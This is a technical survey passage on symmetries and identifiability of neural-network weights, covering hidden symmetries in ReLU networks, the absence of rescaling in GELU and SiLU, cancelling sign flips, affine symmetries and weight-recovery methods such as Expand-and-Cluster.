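Rolnick and Kording (2020) turned this geometry into an algorithm for recovering weights. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, summarize its conditions:

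- The bent hyperplanes cross in general position, so any k of them that meet do so in a set with k fewer dimensions than the input space.
- Neighbouring regions with different sets of active units have different linear formulas, so every piece of a bent hyperplane shows up as a kink. The algorithm needs this only on the part of the input space that it uses.
- The bent hyperplanes of any two units in adjacent layers intersect.

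Grigsby and colleagues call a function-preserving change a hidden symmetry if it is not a combination of permutations and positive rescalings. They report that, by the theorem, networks that meet these conditions have no hidden symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar read the theorem more narrowly. They say it proves uniqueness only among networks that all meet such conditions, and does not determine on which side each unit of the last hidden layer is active. They close both gaps for generic weights by showing that the conditions depend only on the function, and that reversing units in that layer would change the function's linear part.

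Other theorems assume that the layers never get wider from input to output. Phuong and Lampert (2020) showed that if the input and hidden layers of such a network all have width at least 2, some open set of weight settings is identifiable up to permutation and positive rescaling, at least among generic weights. For each weight setting in an open set, the set also contains all sufficiently close ones, so it has positive volume. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023) gave conditions on the weights under which two networks that compute the same function must have the same weights, up to permutation and positive rescaling. These conditions cover some networks that Phuong and Lampert's result does not.

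Grigsby and colleagues proved that networks in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input also have a positive-volume set of weight settings with no hidden symmetries. Neither result covers an architecture that first widens and then becomes narrower than its input, such as one with layer widths 3, 4, 2, 3 and 1.

The 2026 theorem of Grillo and Montúfar closes most of this gap. If the input layer and every hidden layer have width at least 2, and the output layer has any width, then there is a nonempty open set of identifiable weight settings. A setting is identifiable if all weights in the same architecture that compute the same function, including nongeneric weights, differ from it only by permutations and positive rescalings. "Most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, not weight settings, and the paper leaves the volume of the identifiable set as an open question.

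The proof constructs a suitable network layer by layer. Within a chosen region, the hyperplanes of each layer are nearly parallel and never meet, so they cut the region into slabs. At least one unit of the layer is on at every point, which stops the layer from erasing earlier kinks. Grillo and Montúfar then choose the next layer's hyperplanes so that each crosses all the slab boundaries. This produces the intersections the recovery algorithm needs, and small changes to the weights don't remove them.

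That argument proves uniqueness among generic weights. The proof then rules out nongeneric weights by comparing dimensions. The family of functions they compute has fewer dimensions than the family the construction produces, so some smaller open set avoids all of their functions.

The theorem also gives the functional dimension of these architectures, which is the largest number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the function. It equals the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. The proof does not extend to architectures with single-unit layers, because such a layer outputs only one number, which prevents the bent hyperplanes of later layers from crossing as the proof requires. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with such layers have no identifiable weights, but call this somewhat speculative.

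### Units that are always off or always on

ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers also have open sets of weights with hidden symmetries. The second hidden layer receives the outputs of ReLUs, which are never negative, so some of its units may never switch between active and inactive.

A second-layer unit with negative incoming weights and a negative bias is always off. Its outgoing column can then be anything, and its incoming weights can take any negative values. A unit in the first hidden layer can't always be off unless its incoming row is zero, because the input ranges over the whole space and every hyperplane has points on both sides.

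A second-layer unit with positive incoming weights and a positive bias is always on, so it acts as a linear unit. For instance, ReLU(ReLU(x) + 1) = ReLU(x) + 1 for every x. Suppose a network computes

f(x) = o ReLU(ReLU(x) + t) + d

with t positive. This equals o ReLU(x) + ot + d, so we can raise t by 1 and lower the output bias d by o without changing the function. Rescaling could not do this, since it would multiply the unit's incoming weight by the same factor as its bias.

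Two or more always-on units in a layer can also mix, much as units without an activation function can. If W holds their incoming rows and biases and V their outgoing columns, replacing W with MW and V with VM⁻¹ preserves their joint contribution for any invertible matrix M that keeps the entries of MW positive. The monomial theorem does not rule this out, because the pre-activations of these units are always positive.

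Gegenfurtner and colleagues find that k always-on units give k² dimensions of hidden symmetry, assuming generic weights, no superfluous units, and k smaller than the widths of both neighbouring layers. Mixing the units accounts for k² − k of these dimensions, not counting rescaling, and shifting bias between these units and the next layer accounts for the other k.

Grillo and Montúfar argue that a ReLU network can have hidden symmetries without having superfluous units, whereas the only exceptions to Sussmann's theorem for tanh are reducible networks. They consider networks with at least two hidden layers, every width at least 2 and at least four units in the last hidden layer. For these, they state that some open set of weight settings has continuous hidden symmetries, even though no network with narrower hidden layers could compute the same function. The symmetries come from two units that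 are always on.

Their proof counts two dimensions of hidden symmetry for the two units. This omits the trade with the output bias, and the correct count, from the k² formula, is four. The proof works only if this count is smaller than the number of dimensions lost by deleting any hidden unit, which is at least the combined width of the two neighbouring layers. With four, the argument still works unless both neighbours of some hidden layer have width 2.

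### Kinks that later layers hide

Gegenfurtner and colleagues found another hidden symmetry, in which every unit is on for some inputs and off for others. Suppose the second hidden layer has one unit, with pre-activation 2a_1 − a_2 − 4, where a_1 and a_2 are the outputs of two first-layer units. Since a_2 is never negative, the second-layer unit can be on only if a_1 is greater than 2. The first unit's kink, where a_1 starts to rise from zero, therefore has no effect on the output. We can raise the first unit's bias by 1 and lower the second-layer bias from −4 to −6 without changing the network's function. The two changes cancel wherever the second-layer unit is on, and it stays off everywhere else.

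If the second layer has several units, they must all hide the same first-layer kink. Their biases then change together, each in proportion to its weight from the first-layer unit.

For networks with two hidden layers, the paper gives a complete list of causes, provided that the first hidden layer has at least two units and no more units than the input has coordinates. A generic weight setting has hidden symmetries exactly when at least one of these holds:

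- Some second-layer unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias.
- Some second-layer unit has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias.
- For some first-layer unit j, every second-layer unit has a positive weight from j, while its other incoming weights and its bias are negative.

Only signs matter here, so we can compute how often these conditions hold. If each sign is an independent fair coin flip, as it is for weights drawn uniformly from a ball around zero, the identifiable share of weight space is

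(1 − 2^(−n_1))^(n_2) − n_1 2^(−(n_1 + 1)n_2)

where n_1 and n_2 are the widths of the hidden layers. This lies between the upper and lower bounds that Gegenfurtner and colleagues give. The share is 53% for two hidden layers of width 2 and 99% for two of width 10, but only 4% for a layer of 5 units followed by one of 100. A narrow first layer makes it likely that all the signs of some second-layer unit agree, and a wide second layer provides many chances for this to happen.

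Checking a deeper network two layers at a time can miss hidden symmetries. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that a network with three hidden layers can have them even if its first two layers are identifiable on their own and so are its last two. This can happen because the last two layers can receive any input on their own, but in the full network they receive only what the first layer can produce.

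### How often hidden symmetries occur at initialization

Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common hidden symmetries are in networks with random initial weights. Searching for every equivalent weight setting is impractical, so they measured each network's functional dimension. They computed the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights at many random inputs, then took the rank of the matrix of these gradients. A rank below the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units suggests a continuous family of hidden symmetries.

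Each network had one output, and its input and hidden layers all had the same width. The weights were normally distributed with the variance that is standard for ReLU networks, and the biases were small. For each combination of width and depth, the table gives the percentage of 5,000 networks that reached the maximum functional dimension.

| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
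| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

By this measure, at least 95% of the networks with five hidden layers had hidden symmetries. For networks with two hidden layers, the sign formula gives an identifiable share of 85% at width 5 and 99.95% at width 15. The chance of avoiding hidden symmetries seems to fall quickly with depth. Widening the hidden layers raised the share of networks that reached the maximum only when the input became wider too. With the input fixed at 5 coordinates, it slightly reduced that share.

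The method can wrongly suggest that a network has a symmetry. If a weight matters only in a small region that none of the random inputs hit, the estimated dimension is too low. Grigsby and colleagues found, however, that their conclusions did not depend on the number of inputs. The method can also miss symmetries, because a full rank does not exclude isolated equivalent weight settings, such as those that differ by sign flips spread over several units. The networks were very small and untrained, so the percentages are weak evidence about trained networks with thousands of units per layer.

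The networks that fell short of the maximum clustered at dimensions about one layer width apart. Grigsby and colleagues doubted that always-off units were the cause, because such a unit lowers the dimension by about twice the width, counting its incoming and outgoing weights. But these networks have a single output, so each unit in the last hidden layer has only one outgoing weight. An always-off unit there lowers the dimension by the width plus one, after subtracting one for its rescaling symmetry, so such units could explain the clusters.

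## GELU and SiLU: permutations only, and rescaling approximately

Replacing ReLU with GELU or SiLU removes all rescalings from the intertwiner group, leaving only permutations. By the monomial theorem, we only need to solve σ(λz) = μσ(z) for a single hidden unit, with λ and μ nonzero, to prove this. Both functions resemble ReLU away from zero, so rescaling a unit sometimes changes its output very little.

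### Why only λ = 1 works

For GELU the equation is λzΦ(λz) = μzΦ(z). Dividing by λzΦ(z) gives, for every z other than 0,

Φ(λz)/Φ(z) = μ/λ

The right-hand side does not depend on z, so the ratio on the left is a constant c, which Godfrey and colleagues determine as follows. Since Φ is positive, c is positive too. If λ were negative, Φ(λz) would fall as z grows while cΦ(z) would rise, so λ must be positive. Then Φ(λz) and Φ(z) both approach 1 as z grows, so c = 1 and Φ(λz) = Φ(z). Because Φ is strictly increasing, λ = 1, and then μ = 1.

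The same proof works for SiLU with the logistic function s in place of Φ, since s is also positive, strictly increasing and close to 1 for large inputs. For ReLU, only the last step of the proof fails, because the factor that multiplies z jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, and multiplying z by a positive λ doesn't change this factor.

The derivatives at zero give a second proof. Differentiating σ(λz) = μσ(z) at z = 0 gives λσ′(0) = μσ′(0). Both activations have slope 1/2 there, so μ = λ. Differentiating again gives λ²σ″(0) = μσ″(0). The second derivative is nonzero for both activations (about 0.80 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU), so λ² = μ = λ and therefore λ = 1.

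*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives a shorter reason, that σ(αz) = ασ(z) for all z forces α = 1. This condition alone does not exclude rescaling, because the square function also meets it, yet we can multiply a squared unit's incoming weights by λ and divide its outgoing column by λ² without changing the network's function. GELU and SiLU have a nonzero slope at zero, which forces the factors on the unit's input and output to be equal, so for them the condition does exclude rescaling.

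The equation can't hold on a restricted range of inputs either. GELU and SiLU are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point, so if the equation held on any interval of pre-activations, it would hold everywhere. In deep ReLU networks, units that are always on or always off cause hidden symmetries. GELU and SiLU networks lack these symmetries because neither activation is exactly linear on any interval.

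*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats permutation as the only symmetry of a GELU layer. This is correct for the intertwiner group, but some other changes to the weights of several units at once also preserve the layer's function.

### What the length of an incoming row measures

Let t be the signed distance from an input to the hyperplane w_i·x + b_i = 0, so that z_i = ‖w_i‖t. A GELU unit then contributes

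‖w_i‖o_i · tΦ(‖w_i‖t)

ReLU replaces the factor Φ(‖w_i‖t) with a step that does not depend on ‖w_i‖, so only the hyperplane, its active side and the product ‖w_i‖o_i matter. With GELU, ‖w_i‖ also determines how sharply the unit bends, because Φ rises from 0.025 to 0.975 across a band around the hyperplane that is about 3.9/‖w_i‖ wide.

A single unit's output determines the lengths of w_i and o_i. GELU has a minimum of −0.170 at z = −0.752, so the unit's contribution has a dip of depth 0.170‖o_i‖ at a distance of 0.752/‖w_i‖ from z = 0, on the inactive side. Unit 1 in the earlier example has ‖w_1‖ = 2.24 and o_1 = 4, which puts the dip at distance 0.34 with depth 0.68. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing weight would halve both the distance and the depth. SiLU has a deeper minimum of −0.278 at z = −1.278.

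In a transformer, the length of w_i has this meaning only relative to the scale of the MLP's input. The normalization before the MLP usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Halving all the gains and any normalization biases while doubling W₁ leaves the function unchanged. So before comparing row lengths, we should multiply each entry of w_i by the gain of its coordinate.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that models with RMSNorm, a normalization that does not subtract the mean, allow sign flips of individual residual-stream coordinates. These flips change the signs of entries in w_i, but not its length or the unit's activation.

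Batch normalization removes the effect of ‖w_i‖, so how sharply a unit bends depends instead on the scale parameter applied afterwards. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) warn in *Searching for Activation Functions* that some software libraries turn this parameter off by default. This does not limit a ReLU network, because the next layer can supply any missing scale. With SiLU, it fixes how sharply every unit bends, and the paper calls the setting incorrect.

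### How far GELU is from positive homogeneity

Godfrey and colleagues measured how badly GELU fails to be positively homogeneous. They took a standard normal variable X as the pre-activation and computed the root-mean-square error

ξ(λ) = √E[(GELU(λX) − λGELU(X))²]

They wrote that this did not seem easy to evaluate analytically, and estimated it from 100,000 samples. Integration by parts does give an exact formula:

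ξ(λ)² = λ²[K(λ, λ) − 2K(λ, 1) + K(1, 1)]

where K(a, b) = (1/2π)[arctan r + r/(1 + a²) + r/(1 + b²)] and r = ab/√(1 + a² + b²).

For large λ, ξ(λ) grows linearly with a slope of about 0.127. This growth overstates the error in the network's output, because when we multiply a unit's incoming weights by λ, we also divide its outgoing weight column by λ. The error that reaches the output is therefore ξ(λ)/λ times the original weight column. The table's last column shows ξ(λ)/λ divided by 0.652, the root-mean-square value of GELU(X).

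| λ | ξ(λ) | ξ(λ)/λ | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.352 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.137 | 21% |
| 1.1 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.088 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.126 | 19% |

As the incoming weights grow, the compensated unit approaches a ReLU unit, so the error levels off at 0.127, or 19%, the root-mean-square difference between GELU and ReLU. As they shrink, the unit approaches the linear function z/2, which differs from GELU by 64%. Large increases in the incoming weights therefore cause much less error than large decreases.

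Part of the error is a constant that the output bias can absorb. Doubling a unit raises its compensated activation by 0.075 on average. If we subtract 0.075o_i from the output bias, the relative error drops from 14% to 7%. This correction depends on the distribution of the pre-activations, so it is not a symmetry of the function.

### Which pre-activations cause the error

At a single pre-activation z, rescaling by λ and compensating changes the activation by

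z(Φ(λz) − Φ(z))

This expression has the same value at z and −z, and it is never negative when λ is greater than 1. Rescaling is exact at z = 0, where the expression is zero, but fails in a band around it. When λ = 2, the error is 0.004 at z = 0.1, peaks at 0.136 near z = 1, and falls to 0.045 at z = 2, 0.004 at z = 3 and about 0.0001 at z = 4.

At z = 3, the error is 0.14% of the activation. At z = −3, it is almost the whole activation, because GELU(−3) is only −0.004 and doubling z nearly removes it. A unit at z = −3 contributes almost nothing with or without the rescaling, unless its outgoing column is very large.

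With SiLU, rescaling becomes nearly exact only at larger pre-activations. The doubling error peaks at 0.208 near z = 1.75, and is still 0.135 at z = 3 and 0.033 at z = 5. The error lasts longer because the logistic function approaches 1 exponentially, whereas Φ approaches it at the faster rate of a Gaussian tail, and because SiLU bends over a wider range of z. Hendrycks and Gimpel approximate GELU(z) by z·s(1.702z), which equals SiLU(1.702z)/1.702, with an error of at most about 0.02. Multiplying the incoming weights and biases of a GELU layer by 1.702 and dividing its outgoing columns by 1.702 therefore gives a SiLU layer that computes almost the same function.

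For small rescalings, *Nonlinearity-Aware LoRA* (2026) uses a local measure, zσ′(z)/σ(z), which gives the percentage change in the activation when z changes by 1%. It equals 1 wherever a function is positively homogeneous. For SiLU it is

1 + z(1 − s(z))

This is 1 at z = 0, rises to 1.278 at z = 1.278, and returns towards 1 for large z. At z = −1.278, where SiLU reaches its minimum, it is 0, so a small rescaling of the incoming weights has almost no effect on the activation. Dividing the outgoing column to compensate would then introduce an error.

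How well rescaling works in a trained network depends on how widely its pre-activations spread. If they are normally distributed, doubling a GELU unit causes a relative error of 14% when their standard deviation is 1, and 1.5% when it is 5. Godfrey and colleagues chose the standard normal because Hendrycks and Gimpel had argued that neuron inputs are roughly normal, especially with batch normalization. Ramachandran and colleagues plotted the pre-activations of a trained image classifier with SiLU and found that a large percentage lay between −5 and 0. That range includes half of the band where rescaling fails, so neither the standard normal figures nor the large-input limit will describe every network well.

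### Activations with a trainable slope

Ramachandran and colleagues defined Swish more generally than SiLU, as z·s(βz), where β is a constant or a trainable parameter. SiLU is the case β = 1. With β = 0 the function is z/2, and as β grows it approaches ReLU.

If each unit has its own trainable β_i, positive rescaling becomes exact again. For any positive c, the following change preserves the function:

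- multiply w_i and b_i by c
- divide o_i by c
- divide β_i by c

The pre-activation becomes cz, but the input to the logistic function is still β_i z, and dividing o_i by c cancels the remaining factor of c. If β_i may be negative, c may be negative too. The length of β_i w_i, which is invariant under this rescaling, determines how sharply the unit bends, so the length of w_i alone no longer does.

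A trainable slope does not let an MLP compute anything essentially new. For nonzero β_i,

o_i z s(β_i z) = (o_i/β_i) SiLU(β_i z)

so a SiLU unit with incoming weights β_i w_i, bias β_i b_i and outgoing column o_i/β_i does the same job. The only addition is the exactly linear unit at β_i = 0. Any benefit beyond that has to come from how the extra parameter affects training.

Ramachandran and colleagues found that the trained values of β in one image model ranged from 0 to 1.5, with a peak near 1, and took this as a sign that the model used the added flexibility. In an MLP such a spread would be weak evidence, since β can change while the function stays the same. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, trainable β was less accurate than β = 1 on one of their three models (94.5% against 94.7%) and equally accurate on the other two (95.5% and 94.8%). They report improvements from trainable β on some other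 models.

*Noether* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2021) uses continuous symmetries to derive quantities that gradient descent conserves, and includes Swish among its examples. For the rescaling above, gradient descent with infinitely small steps conserves ‖w_i‖² + b_i² − ‖o_i‖² − β_i².

If all units in a layer share one slope β, they must also use the same c, so the layer gains only one continuous degree of freedom. Hendrycks and Gimpel mention that the width of GELU's Gaussian could be trainable, though they kept it at 1 in their experiments. A trainable width would restore rescaling in the same way if it were multiplied by c.

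*SG-Blend* (2025) uses a version of Swish with a trainable β between 0.1 and 10, and subtracts a trainable constant γ from the result. Rescaling this function also requires multiplying γ by c, and c must keep β in its range. The full activation interpolates between this function and GELU, whose width is fixed, so rescaling is lost again whenever GELU has any weight in the mixture.

According to *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), current transformer MLPs typically fix the slope at 1. The paper's method varies the slope of a SwiGLU gate from token to token with the confidence of the router, which assigns tokens to different MLPs. Constant weights cannot reproduce a slope that depends on the input, so this adjustable slope can change what the layer computes.

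## Equivalences that involve several hidden units at once

GELU's intertwiner group contains only permutations, but some GELU layers have equivalent weights that no permutation can produce. The group does not include these equivalences because they depend on relations among the layer's own rows and columns.

### Flipping signs and cancelling the remainder

ReLU, GELU, SiLU and softplus all satisfy

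σ(z) − σ(−z) = z

ReLU, GELU, SiLU and softplus all satisfy σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. The first three have the form z·g(z), where g is the step function, the standard normal CDF Φ or the logistic function respectively, and g(z) + g(−z) = 1 away from zero. For softplus, the difference is log((1 + e^z)/(1 + e^(−z))) = log e^z = z. More generally, an even-plus-linear activation, which has the form e(z) + mz with e even, satisfies σ(z) − σ(−z) = 2mz, and the four activations above have m = 1/2. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) derives a symmetry from this property for every such activation.

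Suppose we change the signs of unit i's incoming row and bias but keep its outgoing column. The unit now contributes o_i σ(−z_i) = o_i σ(z_i) − o_i z_i, so the output loses the term o_i z_i, which is linear in x apart from a constant. If we flip every unit in a set S, the output loses

Σ o_i z_i = (Σ o_i w_iᵀ)x + Σ b_i o_i

where the sums run over S. Adding Σ b_i o_i to the output bias restores the constant part. The flips therefore preserve the function exactly when

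Σ o_i w_iᵀ = 0

A single unit meets this condition only if its row or its column is zero. Two units with nonzero weights meet it only if their rows are parallel, with w_2 = cw_1 and o_2 = −o_1/c for some number c. Three units can meet it even when no two of their rows are parallel.

### Three GELU units

Take three units with incoming rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), no biases and outgoing weights of 1. The rows sum to zero, so we can flip all three:

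GELU(x_1) + GELU(x_2) + GELU(−x_1 − x_2) = GELU(−x_1) + GELU(−x_2) + GELU(x_1 + x_2)

At x = (1, 2), the terms on the left are 0.8413, 1.9545 and −0.0040, and those on the right are −0.1587, −0.0455 and 2.9960. Both sides sum to about 2.792. No permutation turns one network into the other, because they share no incoming row. The identity also holds for ReLU, where both sides equal 3 at this input. Positive rescaling cannot relate those two networks either, because it never reverses a row's direction.

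Theiss and colleagues give a one-input ReLU example, the tent function max(0, 1 − abs(x)). It equals ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), and flipping all three units leaves it unchanged. No smaller ReLU network with one hidden layer computes this function, because it has three kinks and each unit can produce only one. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can therefore have extra equivalences even at minimal width.

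These flips matter for results that assume the intertwiner group is the only source of equivalences. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a network's output respects a symmetry of the input, and its weights are identifiable up to the intertwiner groups, then the symmetry acts on each hidden layer through those groups. The paper also allows for inactive or redundant units by applying the identifiability condition to a smaller network without them.

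The three-unit GELU network has no inactive or redundant units, and its output is the same at x and −x. But its hidden activations at (1, 2) and (−1, −2), the two lists of numbers above, are not permutations of each other. The theorem's conclusion fails for this network because the network doesn't satisfy the theorem's identifiability assumption.

### Why a residual connection does not help

Suppose the flips leave a remainder Mx, with M = Σ o_i w_iᵀ. If the layer also had a trainable linear path around the hidden units, so that it computed W₂σ(W₁x + b) + Cx + d, replacing C by C + M would restore this term for any set of flips. The sign of every hidden unit could then be flipped freely.

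A transformer's residual connection has no such matrix. In h + MLP(LN(h)), the coefficient of h is fixed at 1. Flipping units removes M·LN(h) from the MLP's output, and the residual connection can't restore it, because its coefficient is fixed and it carries h rather than LN(h). The cancellation therefore has to happen inside the MLP.

In SwiGLU, flipping the gate row leaves a quadratic remainder instead of a linear one.

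### Duplicate units and groups with a simple joint output

Redundant hidden units allow further changes. If several units have the same incoming row and bias, the function depends only on the sum of their outgoing columns. If that sum is zero, their shared row can be anything.

We can also combine units whose incoming weights agree only up to sign. Let P be the sum of the outgoing columns of the units with row w and bias b, and N the corresponding sum for those with −w and −b. With an even-plus-linear activation, the units jointly contribute

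(P + N)e(z) + m(P − N)z

If P + N = 0, the even part disappears and a linear function remains. For example, GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, so two GELU units can compute a linear function exactly. Tanh and the sigmoid are each a constant c plus an odd function q, so the units together contribute c(P + N) + (P − N)q(z), which is constant if P = N.

| Group | Incoming weights | Outgoing columns | Joint output |
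|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate units | All equal | Any | That of one unit |
| Zero group | All equal | Sum to zero | Zero |
| Constant unit | Row is zero | Any | Constant |
| Linear group, even-plus-linear σ | Equal up to sign | P + N = 0 | Linear, plus a constant |
| Constant group, constant-plus-odd σ | Equal up to sign | P = N | Constant |

Linear groups can compensate for flips that do not cancel on their own. Suppose a GELU layer contains several such groups, each a pair of units with opposite rows u_j and −u_j and opposite biases. If w_i = Σ c_j u_j, we can flip unit i, then add c_j o_i to the column of each unit with row u_j and subtract it from the column of its partner. The column changes restore the term o_i(w_i·x) that the flip removes, and adjusting the output bias corrects any remaining constant.

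Spare units can also connect weight settings that would otherwise be separate. A layer with six units can hold both sides of the three-unit GELU identity, with the left-hand side multiplied by 1 − t and the right-hand side by t. Increasing t from 0 to 1 continuously turns one three-unit network into the other without changing the function.

### When the list of groups is complete

Theiss and colleagues prove when changes of these kinds connect two networks with one hidden layer. For an even-plus-linear activation without positive rescaling, such as GELU, they group units whose incoming weights are the same up to sign. These changes connect two networks exactly when each group's outgoing columns have the same sum in both networks and the remaining linear and constant terms agree. For ReLU, a group contains all units whose incoming weights and bias are nonzero multiples of one another, and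 each outgoing column is multiplied by the length of its unit's incoming weight vector, including the bias, before summing.

They do not claim that the catalogue covers every pair of networks with the same function, but we can prove that it does for a GELU layer with an output bias. Subtracting one such network from another that computes the same function gives a sum of terms c_q e(w_q·x + b_q), one for each class, plus a linear function and a constant. This total is zero everywhere.

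We restrict x to a line tv, choosing v so that different classes remain different, and differentiate twice with respect to t. The linear and constant terms disappear, and each remaining term becomes a polynomial in t times a Gaussian. Different classes give different Gaussians. For large t, one Gaussian is much larger than all the others, so its coefficient c_q must be zero. Repeating the argument shows that every coefficient is zero, so the two networks meet the criterion.

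So if no row or column is zero and no two units share their incoming weights up to sign, the only equivalent GELU layers of the same width come from permutations and cancelling flips. The same proof works for ReLU, with kinks in place of Gaussians.

Other activations have equivalences outside the catalogue. Theiss and colleagues classify the 21 coordinatewise activations in the software library JAX. Apart from the identity, nine are even-plus-linear, six are constant-plus-odd and five are neither. One of those five is ReLU6, which clips ReLU's output at 6. But ReLU6 satisfies

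ReLU6(z) = ½ ReLU6(2z) + ½ ReLU6(2z − 6)

so two units with different biases can replace one. This replacement is not in the catalogue, which combines only units whose incoming weights agree up to sign or, for ReLU-like activations, up to scale.

### Affine symmetries

Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, use an equation of this kind, for ReLU clipped at 1, to motivate a more general definition. An affine symmetry of σ is a finite set of numbers for which

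Σ α_s σ(β_s t + γ_s) = ζ for every number t

The definition of an affine symmetry also requires that no smaller subset of its terms is linearly dependent together with the constant function. Tanh has the affine symmetry tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0, and the sigmoid has s(t) + s(−t) = 1. The intertwiner group can leave out many equivalences. For clipped ReLU it contains only permutations, but repeatedly replacing one unit with two gives infinitely many networks of different widths with the same function.

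By the main theorem, applying affine symmetries repeatedly to a network produces every network with the same function, unless some network with no internal symmetries outputs zero on every input. Vlačić and Bölcskei show that no such zero network exists for tanh and a class of similar activations. Repeated affine symmetries therefore account for all equivalences between tanh networks of any depth, including those with missing or skipped connections between layers, except for degenerate networks with units that cannot affect the output.

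Such a zero network exists for GELU. Subtracting one side of the three-unit identity from the other gives six units that always sum to zero. An affine symmetry can relate only units with parallel rows, because all its terms depend on a single number t. The only parallel rows in this network belong to pairs such as GELU(x_1) and GELU(−x_1), whose difference is x_1 rather than a constant. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not cover GELU.

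GELU has some nontrivial affine symmetries, such as GELU(t) − GELU(−t) − GELU(t + 1) + GELU(−t − 1) = −1. They involve only parallel rows, so they cannot produce the three-unit flip. Vlačić and Bölcskei mention that the right-hand side could be a linear function of t, which would include GELU(t) − GELU(−t) = t, but they leave that extension out of their theory.

The theorem also assumes that we know the function on its whole domain, and its proof gives no procedure for finding the weights.

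### Recovering a network from its outputs

Expand-and-Cluster, a method by Martinelli and colleagues, is designed to find a teacher network's weights. It trains several student networks to imitate the teacher, and gives them wider hidden layers because students of the teacher's own width often get stuck during training. For one teacher with four inputs and four hidden units, none of 20 equally wide students reached zero error.

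In a wider student that matches the teacher, some units copy the teacher's incoming rows and the rest form redundant groups like those in the table. Only the copied rows recur across students, so the method clusters the rows from all students, keeps the large, well-aligned clusters and merges each into one unit. It then trains the recovered network further.

With students four times as wide as the teacher, the method recovered 118 of 150 small artificial teachers, or 79%. In 111 of those it also found the correct number of units, and in the other seven it found at most four too many. Recovery was hardest when the teacher had many hidden units per input. The teachers used the activation softplus(z) + s(4z), which is neither even-plus-linear nor constant-plus-odd, so the success rate does not measure how well the method handles flips.

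Tests on image classifiers included even-plus-linear activations such as GELU and ReLU. For a GELU teacher with 64 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits, the method returned 8% more units than the teacher had. The recovered rows had an average cosine distance of 0.00014 from the teacher's, where 0 means the same direction. For ReLU, the excess was 12% on the same data and 92% on CIFAR-10. Several of the paper's results exceed the overhead reported in its abstract, which is below 10%.

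For even-plus-linear activations, the method gives every row a standard sign before clustering. It then fits a linear function and a constant to correct for wrong signs, so the recovered network can contain a linear path that the teacher lacks. Martinelli and colleagues conclude that with these activations, each row can be identified only up to sign.

For a whole layer with generic weights, if we know the outgoing columns and the rows up to sign, the function's linear part determines all the signs. This linear part is ½Σ o_i w_iᵀ for GELU, and it is different for every choice of signs unless some set of flips cancels.

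### Different hidden activations for the same function

Redundant groups also affect comparisons of hidden activations. Researchers often compare networks with each other, or with brains, using a similarity matrix that holds the inner product of the hidden activations for each pair of inputs. Theiss and colleagues study how much this matrix can change while the network's function stays the same.

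If the inputs are affinely independent (no input is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed), we can add redundant units to any ReLU network until the correlation between its matrix and any chosen reference matrix is almost 1 or almost −1. For P inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum width are enough, which is 4,949 for 100 inputs. A high or low similarity score alone is therefore weak evidence of what a wide network computes.

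Keeping only the equivalent ReLU networks with the smallest sum of squared weights can remove much of this freedom, because those networks usually share one similarity matrix. They are guaranteed to share it if the matrices formed from each class's total outgoing column and its incoming weights, including the bias, are linearly independent. This condition also rules out cancelling flips. The tent function fails it, and its two three-unit versions have the same minimum sum of squared weights but different hidden activations.

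Theiss and colleagues also trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR, a task with four inputs at the corners of a square. Only 296 reached the target loss, and these fell into six clusters, in two families of three. Similarity matrices from different families were nearly uncorrelated.

Within each family, the idealized versions of the three solutions agree everywhere on the square but differ outside it. For example, with u = (x_2 − x_1)/√2, two of them are

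ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) − 1/√2 and 2 ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + √2) + 1/√2

On the square, u is at least −√2, so the unit ReLU(u + √2) equals the linear function u + √2. It supplies the linear term by which ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) differ. A single ReLU unit can therefore compensate for a flip when the inputs cover only a limited region, but not on the whole input space.

### Generic and trained weights

For generic weights, no set of flips cancels. The flips of a nonempty set S of units cancel only if Σ_{i∈S} o_i w_iᵀ = 0. For each S, the weights that satisfy this condition have measure zero, and a layer has finitely many choices of S. Weights with duplicate units or zero columns also have measure zero. This agrees with the statement by Shahverdi and colleagues that almost all weights are identifiable in several practical architectures.

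In a large layer, even approximate cancellation is unlikely by chance. Exact cancellation requires the product of the flipped units' outgoing and incoming matrices to be zero, which gives 589,824 equations for a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs. The ranks of the two matrices can then add up to at most the number of flipped units, so with fewer than 1,536 flipped units, at least one matrix must have less than full rank. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, the expected squared size of the remainder grows in proportion to the number of flipped units.

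Training can produce special weights when a layer is much wider than its task requires. The students in Expand-and-Cluster are an example, although larger students contained only approximate copies of the teacher's units because they did not reach zero error. Moving part of an outgoing column between two near-copies changes the output slightly. Widening a trained network by copying its units creates exact duplicates, which further training may separate.

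Symmetric tasks can also favour weights that allow cancelling flips. Without hidden biases, a GELU layer gives the same output at x and −x for every x exactly when Σ o_i w_iᵀ over all its units is zero, so a network that learns such a function must meet the flip condition. The XOR labels have this symmetry, and 171 of the 296 successful networks belonged to the two clusters in which the units have opposite rows and equal outgoing weights. When such a pair is exact and has no biases, flipping both units only swaps them, which is already a permutation symmetry.

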